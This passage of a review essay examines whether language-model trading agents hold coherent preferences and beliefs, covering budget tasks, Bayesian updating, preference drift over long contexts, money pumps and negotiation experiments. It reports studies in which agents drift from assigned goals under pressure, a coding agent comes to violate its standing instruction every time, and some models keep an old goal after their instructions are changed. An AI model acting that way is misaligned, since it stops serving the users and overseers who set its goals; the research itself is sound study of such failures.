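The tasks differed in subject and setting, so the researchers gave another 302 customers three budget tasks, on risk, sharing and food. Scores on these tasks correlated moderately. In data from an earlier experiment, the researchers found a rank correlation of 0.51 between scores on risk and on time. Within the supermarket, scores correlated only weakly to moderately between categories of food and between periods. People's consistency carried over fairly well from one experimental task to another, but not from experiments to shopping.

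Part of the gap may come from the data. Supermarket choices were more random and depended on seasons, discounts and the time of day, which makes a score less reliable and hides any correlation. But the researchers also found that cognitive ability, practice over the rounds and simple rules of thumb affected consistency in the experiment, while shopping experience affected it in the store. If the budget task partly measures cognitive ability, and cognitive ability helps people build wealth, the score could predict wealth without predicting how consistently people shop. That would fit the earlier finding that people with higher scores are wealthier.

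Trading can change how consistent people are. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Economists call this a preference reversal. A trader can exploit it in the same way as the hotel prices, by selling someone the unlikely prize at their high price, swapping it for the likely one, which they prefer, and buying that back at their lower price. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) describes experiments in which arbitrage in one market also changed people's choices in another. Something must therefore connect the two tasks, even if it is only a lesson about being careful with prices.

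A deployed language model can't learn this lesson in quite the same way, because a bad trade can affect its later choices only while the record stays in its context. The closest equivalent is a change made during training. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which training a model to forecast outcomes correctly also reduced the arbitrage available against its forecasts, although the researchers had not trained it to be consistent. This is a kind of spillover, but accurate and coherent forecasting are much more similar than dividing a budget and haggling.

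## Do measured preferences govern what agents do?

Most tests described so far compare a model's answers to one set of questions with its answers to another. A trading agent also has to act, for example by searching harder for something it ranks highly or by refusing a bad offer for it. A model's answers could be perfectly consistent and still have little influence on what it does.

### Working for a preferred outcome

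*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether models do better work when an outcome they prefer is at stake. The utilities it fitted to seven models predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. Many of the outcomes involved saving lives, such as those of 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a named country. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, says most of the rankings made intuitive sense, with more lives ranked above fewer and elephants above cockroaches.

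Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two entries without seeing the named outcomes.

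The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the stakes made no detectable difference. The models could have written better and the judges could have noticed, since entries written with an added plea to do well won 76.8 percent of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave 61.2 percent. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than a competition with no outcome attached.

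The models did respond to one kind of consequence. When winning would fund a harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written for no cause. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models not to help. A consequence in the prompt can therefore affect a model's work, but the fitted utilities did not predict how well it wrote.

This suggests that an agent that ranks a snowboard above a bicycle won't necessarily bargain harder for the snowboard. It is much weaker evidence about which swaps the agent will accept. Accepting a swap means choosing between two named things, which is much more like answering the questions that measured the preferences than like writing an essay. The experiment didn't test such choices, and it left out the strongest models because of cost.

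### Advice and performance

In a UK AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models, which they don't name, ranked possible recipients of donations. They then checked whether the models' behaviour in separate conversations matched those rankings, without telling the models to act on their preferences.

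| Behaviour | Rank correlation with measured preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing 100,000 dollars among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Answering instead of refusing when asked for such advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for a recipient | Clearly positive for two of five models |
| Success on web research and hacking tasks | No effect found |

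The link between measured preferences and behavior is strongest where the model chooses between named recipients. Dividing the 100,000 dollars is much like a budget task in which every good has the same price. On the reading questions, one model showed the opposite pattern and two showed none. Even in the model with the strongest positive correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. The web research and hacking tasks had too few runs to detect an effect that small.

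The prompt for advice on two recipients acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the models to rely on their own preferences. Shopping requests are often subjective too, and someone who asks an agent for "a nice snowboard" may well get the one the model prefers. So a model's preferences can influence a purchase even if they don't increase the model's effort.

### From allocation questions to games

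*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides the closest evidence on moving from one-shot allocations to a series of decisions. The researchers gave 15 preference tests to three mid-sized models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Several were budget tasks in which the model divided money between itself and others or spent it on the environment.

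The same models then played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's strategy. Each player received ten tokens a round. In the public goods game, contributing tokens raises the players' total earnings but lowers the contributor's own. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose much of their money unless they contribute enough in total. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much.

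Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the tests and to each game. Apart from a constant scaling factor, it is:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + nE

X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights the model places on money, equality and the environment are m, q and n, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner.

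When the models had no instructions about what to value, *a* was about one half for all three in the tests, so a token for the partner counted as much as a token for the model. In every game, *a* was close to zero. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the tests.

Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. Ignoring equality and the environment, a model with a = 0.5 values contributing a token at 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.1 and should give all ten, while a model with a = 0 values it at −0.6 and should give none. Someone relying on the tests would therefore predict the opposite of what a selfish player does, but Muse and Qwen kept high payoffs for themselves in this game and left their partners with little.

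Abels and colleagues found that the models earned more for themselves than the tests implied even in final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. A failure to think several rounds ahead would not explain the gap in those rounds, even if the models cared about their partners.

Behaviour in one game was more informative about behaviour in another. For this comparison, the researchers gave the models personas, which are instructions about what to value. They estimated how each model made decisions in one game, including how often it looked only one round ahead, repeated its last move or chose at random, and used those estimates to predict its choices in the other two. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model pursued its persona's priorities perfectly. Estimates from the collective-risk game gave the most accurate predictions. Estimates from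 the common-pool game gave the least accurate ones, and they predicted Muse's moves in the public goods game less accurately than assuming it followed its persona perfectly.

The persona results also show how much the setting matters. Models told to value only the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Models whose personas gave the environment no weight still averaged about 0.21 in the tests, compared with 0.03 in the games.

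Adding rounds to a budget test would make it more precise, but it would still measure preferences that may not carry over to trade. A short trading game would probably predict losses in other trading games better, because the agent has to deal with another party and live with its earlier choices. The evidence for this is limited to three models and to partners who followed announced rules, and it concerns what the models value, not how consistently they value it. A model could score 1 on budget tasks and be just as consistent in a game while following a different utility function in each.

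### Beliefs and bets

An agent's trades depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a used snowboard is cracked. The seller then refuses to send photographs, which the agent considers three times as likely if the board is cracked as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's estimate of the chance of a crack should rise to (0.2 × 3)/(0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or about 43 percent. An agent that moves to 73 percent overestimates the chance by 30 percentage points.

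Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* and found that errors of this size were common. They showed each model part of a patient's record, asked for the probability that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used the answers to calculate what the second probability should have been. The models' second probabilities differed from the calculated ones by up to 30 percent on average. On a measure that gives more weight to large errors, the difference ranged from about 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In six of the seven models, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though it was based on more information.

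*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) is more encouraging. It found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of model size and how closely models' belief updates followed Bayes' theorem. It also suggests that measures based on the size of errors, like the one Pal and colleagues used, may penalise models for giving more confident answers.

Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on 366 open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model gave its own probability for an event, then saw the market's probability and placed a bet. A model that believes an event is 60 percent likely should bet that it will happen if the market's probability is 45 percent. No model, under any of the instructions, bet more than 79 percent of the time on the side its stated belief favoured, and the GPT models bet against their beliefs more often than not. When the belief and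 the market price are close, a small change in the model's estimate can switch the side it favours, but random changes alone wouldn't make a model bet against its belief most of the time. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the results either, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin.

A trader could profit from this. Suppose the agent in the example spends 55 cents on a contract that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen, even though it estimates that the contract is worth 40 cents.

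Pal and colleagues also tested whether models that do well on static forecasting questions bet more in line with their beliefs, which is close to the modest claim. The rank correlations between forecasting performance and betting in line with beliefs ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. For calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often events happen, the correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. Seven models are too few to measure either relationship well, but the results give little reason to rely on a static score.

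Stated beliefs can also be an incomplete guide to decisions without being wrong. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability of an illness and, in a separate conversation, decide whether to diagnose it. In all 16 combinations of model and diagnostic task, the decisions contained information about who was ill that the stated probabilities did not. If the probabilities had captured everything behind the decisions, then among patients given the same probability, those the model diagnosed would have been no more likely to be ill than the others.

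Most of the gaps were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced errors in predicting the illness by an average of 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. In all but one of the 16 combinations, the choices were consistent with a model that becomes more willing to diagnose an illness as its stated probability rises. This kind of mismatch doesn't necessarily hurt an agent, because its decisions drew on better information than its reports did. It matters more to researchers who want to predict trades from reported beliefs. Yamin and colleagues also found that models whose decisions matched their beliefs well didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities, so the two need separate tests.

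### Stronger models

More recent evidence suggests that the gap between belief and action narrows as models improve. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

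The models also received the same decision in three forms. For example, a prompt could tell the model to test a patient for kidney disease if the chance of it exceeds one third, state that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, or offer a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected score should act at the same probability in all three. Weaker models didn't, and often bet only at a higher probability. These framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

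This seems to conflict with the Metaculus results, but those came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are much older than GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested. Smolin and Wilder's bets also involved no market price, so the models didn't have to weigh their own estimate against someone else's. Repeating the Metaculus test on current models would show how much each difference matters.

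The improvement is good news for users who give an agent a clear rule. It is weaker evidence about the agent's own preferences, because in most of these decisions the prompt supplied the goal and the model only had to combine it with a belief. Each decision was also a single choice, with no later offers to consider.

### Why a preference may not carry over

A measured preference may come from the question itself. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), at the Federal Reserve, found that most models favour equal splits when dividing money, but hiding the social context changes their choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar effect in shopping. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised premium choices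 by 248 percent, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised them by 36 percent.

A trader who chooses how offers are worded can exploit such a preference. Suppose an agent will pay 200 dollars for a snowboard described as a treat, but will sell it for 150 when the trader talks about clearing out unused equipment. The trader sells it the board, buys it back and keeps 50 dollars each time. The shopping study measured which products models chose, not what they would pay, so it doesn't show that this would work. But a budget test that uses only one wording would miss this weakness.

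A model may also have a stable preference and set it aside to serve the user. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when a task is framed as helping someone. The writing experiment fits this, since a plea to do well improved the work and a preferred outcome didn't. If the user's instructions determine every choice, a trader can't exploit cycles in the model's own preferences. An agent told to buy the cheapest board in a given size only has to compare sizes and prices. Its budget score then describes preferences it won't use, so neither a high nor a low score would help predict whether a trader could exploit it.

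Few instructions settle every choice, however. If the user asks for a good board for under 200 dollars, many boards qualify, and the donation advice suggests that the model's preferences will decide between them. A trader could offer a series of swaps between boards that all meet the instructions, charging a small fee for each swap. The agent would then be open to a money pump within the user's limits.

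An agent may also have stable preferences and try to follow them, but plan badly. If its preferences are complete, transitive and unchanging, and it accepts only swaps it prefers, each swap leaves it better off by its own standards, even if it never looks past the current offer. It may miss a better deal later, but it can't end up with the board it started with and less money. Poor planning can cost the agent money when its preferences contain a cycle or a gap, or when it misjudges what an offer is worth.

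A failure to plan ahead can't explain the selfish play in the final rounds of the games, and Abels and colleagues leave its cause open. The models may have thought that the allocation questions called for fairness and the games called for scoring points. In that case, the apparent goal changed along with the wording.

A trader can also exploit an agent's misjudgements, because the trader often controls what the agent learns and when. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models at first updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so as a game went on. Suppose a seller knows that a snowboard has a glowing review and a deep scratch. An agent that overreacts to news might pay 180 dollars after reading the review, then sell the board back for 130 after hearing about the scratch. An agent that gave each fact its proper weight might pay at most 160 dollars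 and refuse to sell for less than 150.

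## How preferences change over long contexts

Preference drift is a change in what an agent's choices favour as its context grows, without a relevant reason. An agent that reads a glowing review of a product and then hears about a scratch has new information to react to. But an agent's choices can also change just because its context has grown, even when it has learned nothing new about the goods.

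Suppose an agent prefers a snowboard to a bicycle at the start of a run, but prefers the bicycle 200 messages later. If it learned in between that the snowboard is cracked, a fresh copy of the model given only that fact should change its answer too. If the agent picks the snowboard 60 percent of the time at both points, the two answers differ because of noise. Drift would change that percentage. Drift can also reverse a preference between just two options over time, whereas a preference cycle exists at a single moment and needs at least three.

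### What a growing context does

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier text when it picks the next word, and the total amount of attention is fixed. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) shows that if a model spread its attention evenly, the share on the original prompt would shrink in inverse proportion to the length of the context. A 500-token instruction would get half the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1 percent in one of 50,000. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but old instructions do seem to lose influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models followed users' stated preferences less well as the context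 grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same context length, they did even worse when unrelated conversations came between the preferences and the final question.

The agent's own past actions also fill the context, and a model may treat them as examples to follow. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 20-turn conversations with three open models. On one set of requests, a model that had just refused refused again 90 percent of the time, and a model that had just complied complied again 67 percent of the time. These figures would add up to 100 percent if the previous turn made no difference, but they add up to 157. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so some of the persistence may come from that similarity. The effect weakened when they shuffled the topics, which fits either explanation.

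Models don't always repeat their earlier choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models choose repeatedly between two actions with equal odds. When they could see their past choices, five models switched actions in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, apparently to even out how often they chose each action.

Other parties write much of the rest of an agent's context. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favour speed over security and code comments that supported security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but violated it every time by the ninth task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely violated it. When the instruction was to favour security and the comments supported speed, the models drifted little. Comments seem to sway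 a model most when they support something it already values.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. On political questions, it changed 13.5 percent after long reading and 1.7 percent after doing its own research. Some of this is not drift, since an argument can be a good reason to change one's mind and some answers would change if the question were simply repeated. In a separate test with one-sided persuasion, stated positions shifted mostly in the first few rounds, but the actions the models chose kept shifting throughout the conversation. Asking an agent about its views early in a run could therefore miss much of the later change in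 its behavior.

### Fund managers under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive measurements of goal drift in agents. They put each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The models then received emails and news stories containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2.

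After 30 rounds of trading, the agents told to cut emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37, and those told to maximise profits had scores of 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits until the fund reached a target, then go back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 rounds of pursuing profits, a history of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so an agent's holdings can still reflect an earlier goal after its purchases have changed.

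To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the instruction explains little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies, which suggests that the agents were imitating their own history. Most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

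Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. With profit as the goal, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all showed practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted during its 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to it. When the transcript included a long phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 always recovered fully within ten rounds.

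The pressure part of this experiment continued a single GPT-4o mini run, and most models recovered much better in a second simulation, about prioritizing patients in an emergency room. Still, the situation is realistic for shopping agents. A company may use a cheap model for routine messages and a stronger one for the purchase, and the stronger model then reads everything the cheap one did.

Another of the team's tests produced the opposite fault. Each model pursued profits for 15 rounds, and the researchers then rewrote its original instructions to prioritise emissions. When run without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the old goal. That is bad for a user who has changed their mind, but a trader would struggle to exploit such an agent by changing its preferences, because its history keeps it pursuing the old goal.

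All of these experiments test goals assigned to the model, whereas a budget task usually measures what the model chooses without an assigned goal. The experiments show that context can change an agent's purchases, but even if an agent keeps its assigned goal, its choices might still drift where its instructions leave them open.

### Whether drift settles

If drift kept growing, every long run would eventually go wrong. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They measure drift at turn t by a number D(t), which compares the model's probabilities for the next words with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that reads the same conversation. It is 0 when the two agree exactly. Their equation is:

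D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Drift at the next turn equals current drift, plus a systematic change g that depends on current drift, plus random noise η, minus the effect δ of any reminder. If g is negative when drift is high and positive when it is low, drift fluctuates around a finite level, D*. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted average change per turn was 29.2 − 1.432D, where D is current drift. This is zero at D = 20.4, the estimate of D*. From 25, drift would fall by about 6.6 on average at the next turn, and from 15 it would rise by about 7.7.

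The experiments measured drift on a rewriting task with increasingly conflicting requests and in simulated customers of shops and airlines. Drift fluctuated but did not keep growing. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average drift by 6 to 12 percent. On the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level of drift from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

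The reminders look useful, but the evidence for a restoring force is weaker than it seems. If a model never drifted and differed from GPT-4.1 only by a constant amount plus independent noise, an unusually high value would still usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be −1. The fitted slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders were close to that, at −0.957 and −1.049. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.444. Taken literally, this means that each deviation from D* leads to one 1.44 times as large in the other direction, so the deviations would keep growing. The runs lasted only about eight to ten turns, too few to tell whether an agent that trades for hundreds of turns would settle.

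Even a small, stable amount of drift can matter to a trader, because it may reverse the choice of an agent that only slightly prefers the snowboard.

Models can also drift when nobody else adds anything to the context. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had small open models answer the same multiple-choice question over and over, with each answer joining the context for the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities of the possible answers shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers compared this with what statisticians call the martingale property:

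E[θ(n+k) | the first n answers] = θ(n)

Here θ(n) is the model's set of probabilities after n answers, and E is the average over the possible next k answers. The property requires the model's current probabilities to equal the average of its probabilities after k more answers. For example, a forecaster who expects to say 60 percent tomorrow has no good reason to say 50 percent today. The early shift was much smaller when the model started with five answers it had given in separate conversations.

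An agent can lose money if its beliefs shift in a predictable way. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) recalls the classical result that an agent that doesn't update by Bayes' theorem is open to a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose an agent gives an event a 50 percent chance now and will reliably say 60 percent after a few more answers. A trader pays the agent 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, then sells the ticket back for 60 cents after the shift. The agent loses 10 cents whether or not the event happens.

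### From drift to a pump

An agent whose preferences drift can lose money in the same way. Suppose an agent values C bags of coffee and T bags of tea at C^0.6 × T^0.4 early in a run and at C^0.4 × T^0.6 later. On a budget task, it would spend 60 percent of its money on coffee early on and 40 percent later. It maximises a sensible utility function each time, so it scores 1 on both tasks.

The agent starts with 50 bags of coffee and 50 of tea, which it values at 50. A trader offers to swap them for 75 bags of coffee and 28 of tea. The agent values these at 50.6, so it accepts. Later, after its preferences have drifted, it values the same 75 and 28 bags at only 41.5. The trader offers 42 bags of each, which the agent values at 42, so it accepts again. It has now lost 8 bags of each, or 16 percent of its goods, although it preferred what it was getting at the time of each trade.

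If the agent's preferences now stay where they are, the agent has made one costly mistake and the trader can't exploit it again. To repeat the pump, the trader must be able to move the agent's preferences back. Each round trip would then take another 16 percent of what the agent has left, so after four the agent would have about half of what it started with.

The trader may not have to cause the preference change. If the agent's software opens a new conversation every morning, and the agent keeps its goods but not its record of earlier trades, its early preferences return each morning. Reminders of the user's instructions could have the same effect. A reminder every 50 turns may reduce average drift, but if the agent drifts again after each one, a trader can make one offer just before a reminder and another just after it. Repeating the instructions before every trade would be safer, because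 the agent would always decide in roughly the same state. A record of past holdings would also help, since an agent that knew it once had 50 bags of each could refuse a trade that would leave it with 42.

### Repeating a budget task during a run

A simple check for drift is to give the agent the same budget task at several points in a long run and compare its choices. At each point, the researcher should copy the context, ask the questions in the copy and then discard it. Otherwise the agent would see its earlier answers, and in *Do Language Models Mix?* seeing such a record was enough to change later choices. Asking each question several times at each point would separate drift from noise. Repeating the test after meaningless text of the same length would show whether the content of the run matters or only its length.

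The researcher should compare how the agent divides the same budget at each point in the context, rather than use the efficiency score. When coffee and tea both cost 1 and the budget is 100, the agent in the example buys 60 bags of coffee and 40 of tea early on, and 40 of coffee and 60 of tea later. Both bundles cost 100, so neither choice reveals a strict preference and the pair satisfies GARP. Varying the prices hardly helps, because no pair of one early and one late purchase by this agent can score below 0.98 at any prices. Echenique's example of Alice and Bob shows that the score can miss how often preferences change. Here the score barely reflects a change that costs the agent 16 percent per round trip.

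Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest work is *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used saved copies of real programming sessions. The researchers put the same 25 questions to copies from 12 points in their main session, which ran to 9,643 agent steps. A few questions were about preferences, such as the model's favourite programming language.

Models that would normally say they have no preferences often named a favourite after a long session. Of 23 models, 17 moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with copies that had read filler text of the same length. The change often appeared by the first point tested rather than building up steadily. Summarising the conversation to save space did not reliably undo it. But the study scored how much each answer sounded like an assistant's, and a model that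 starts to admit a preference for Python may not have changed how it ranks languages.

A budget task given to a copy also relies on questions, and the agent's answers may stay the same while its conduct changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing assigned characters described themselves almost identically at turns 6 and 18, although observers rated them as expressing those characters less strongly at turn 18. The fund managers' answers matched their conduct more closely, as those that had drifted further were more likely to state the wrong goal when asked. A researcher could check for a gap between answers and conduct by offering the copies real swaps of the same goods alongside the budget questions.

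Ding and colleagues also found that inserting one short exchange, with a reminder of the model's role and a sample answer, restored the usual manner of nearly all the models they tried it on. Control exchanges suggested that part of this effect did not depend on the reminder's content. This is convenient for developers, but if preferences between goods respond in the same way, a trader could restore a model's earlier preferences with a single message.

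## What happens when someone trades against the agent

A trader can take money from an agent whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Suppose four agents each finish a day of trading with one used snowboard, having spent 50 dollars more than they needed to.

One agent fell for a money pump. It started with a board, swapped it for a bicycle, the bicycle for skis and the skis for the original board, and paid 50 dollars in fees because it preferred what it was getting each time. Another agent made a poor bargain, paying 200 dollars to a seller who would have taken 150. A third was deceived by a seller who hid a crack in the board, and paid 200 dollars when it would have paid only 150 had it known. The last agent failed to follow its instructions, paying 200 dollars after its user had told it to spend no more than 150.

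If each agent were replaced by one with the same information, haggling skill and obedience, but with a single fixed ranking of goods and money, the replacement would refuse at least one of the three swaps. The poor bargain, the deception and the overspending would still happen. Only the money pump, then, directly tests whether an agent's preferences are coherent. Measuring exploitation loss requires the same comparison, because if the consistent agent used as a baseline were also a better haggler, the real agent's bad haggling would look like incoherence.

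Random mistakes don't fit neatly into any of these groups. An agent that randomly accepts one bad swap in ten has coherent preferences but sometimes fails to act on them, so its losses are most like those of an agent that fails to follow its task.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* that evaluations of language models mainly measure accuracy and often don't test whether a model can withstand manipulation. Adding an adversary to the test helps, but you can't tell from the agent's final balance which kind of loss it suffered.

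### Pumps built from a model's own answers

The closest work to a direct test is *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper presented at a conference in Paris in 2025. According to Andrews, they observed that a trader can directly exploit language models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive preferences with money pumps. The money pumps belong in the first group of losses, and the Dutch books are the equivalent for beliefs.

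This finding counts against any general claim that language models are immune to money pumps. But refuting the strong claim about budget scores would require pumping a model that had also scored high on budget tasks, and no published study seems to have shown both results in the same model.

There are also two ways to demonstrate a pump. A researcher can ask a model about each pair of goods in separate conversations, find a cycle in its answers, and calculate what a trader would earn. Or the researcher can make the offers one after another to an agent that remembers what it has paid and can refuse. The calculation assumes that the agent would make the trades its answers imply, which the evidence on measured preferences makes doubtful. No later experiment seems to have made a whole series of pump offers to an agent and counted its losses.

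The guaranteed profits that Andrews and Sarkar found against models' forecasts are calculations of this sort. They use probabilities that each model gave in separate conversations, and the models never had a chance to turn down a bet. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* warns that a counterparty could use cyclic choices to extract wealth from the person an agent works for. But the twelve models it tested ranked portfolios almost without cycles, so someone trading portfolios with them would have found few cycles to exploit.

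Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper also propose repairs, and other researchers have had some success making models more coherent. Andrews cites work in which Kim and colleagues reduced the predictable shifts in models' beliefs by fine-tuning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports fine-tuning an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and the model's choices matched the targets closely. A model that ranks all portfolios by one formula can't have cyclic preferences among them, but its choices between snowboards and bicycles may be no more coherent than before.

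Even a successful repair protects the agent only from money pumps. Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible utility function. An agent that consistently values any used snowboard at 1,000 dollars is safe from pumps, but it will pay far too much for one.

### Haggling over a car

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents negotiating the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, model, colour, delivery time and warranty. The researchers gave each agent private weights for these terms, so they could calculate what any contract was worth to either side. They scored contracts on a scale where 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the value of the agent's ideal contract. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. The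 main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's average result | Seller's average result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted did no better than sellers who didn't, and probably did worse. Their average result fell by an amount small enough to be chance, but the buyers' average result rose by too much to be chance. Informed agents' written reasoning shows that they usually understood the other side's priorities early in the negotiation. Sellers then used this knowledge to please the buyer, often without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice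 in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than 1,000 dollars.

In 123 sales of a sedan, the final price followed the first price that either side named and depended only weakly on how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. With informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent and brought the deals no closer to efficient ones.

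These are all bad deals. The weights gave every agent a complete and consistent ranking of contracts, but the agents gained little from it.

However, opening prices could lead to a real pump if the same agent both buys and sells. Suppose an agent estimates a snowboard's fair price as halfway between $150 and the trader's opening price. The trader opens at $250 and sells the agent the board for $200. Later the trader opens at $50 and buys it back for $100. The agent has lost $100, although both prices were fair by its own estimates. This could not have happened in the car experiment, because each agent was either a buyer or a seller and made at most one deal.

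### Misleading claims about groceries

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether deception costs agents more than clumsy haggling does, using ten cheap goods such as rice, soap and tuna. Each seller had a lowest acceptable price, and each buyer had a higher maximum price. For a kilo of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. The gap between the two limits is the surplus, the total the two sides can gain from a deal.

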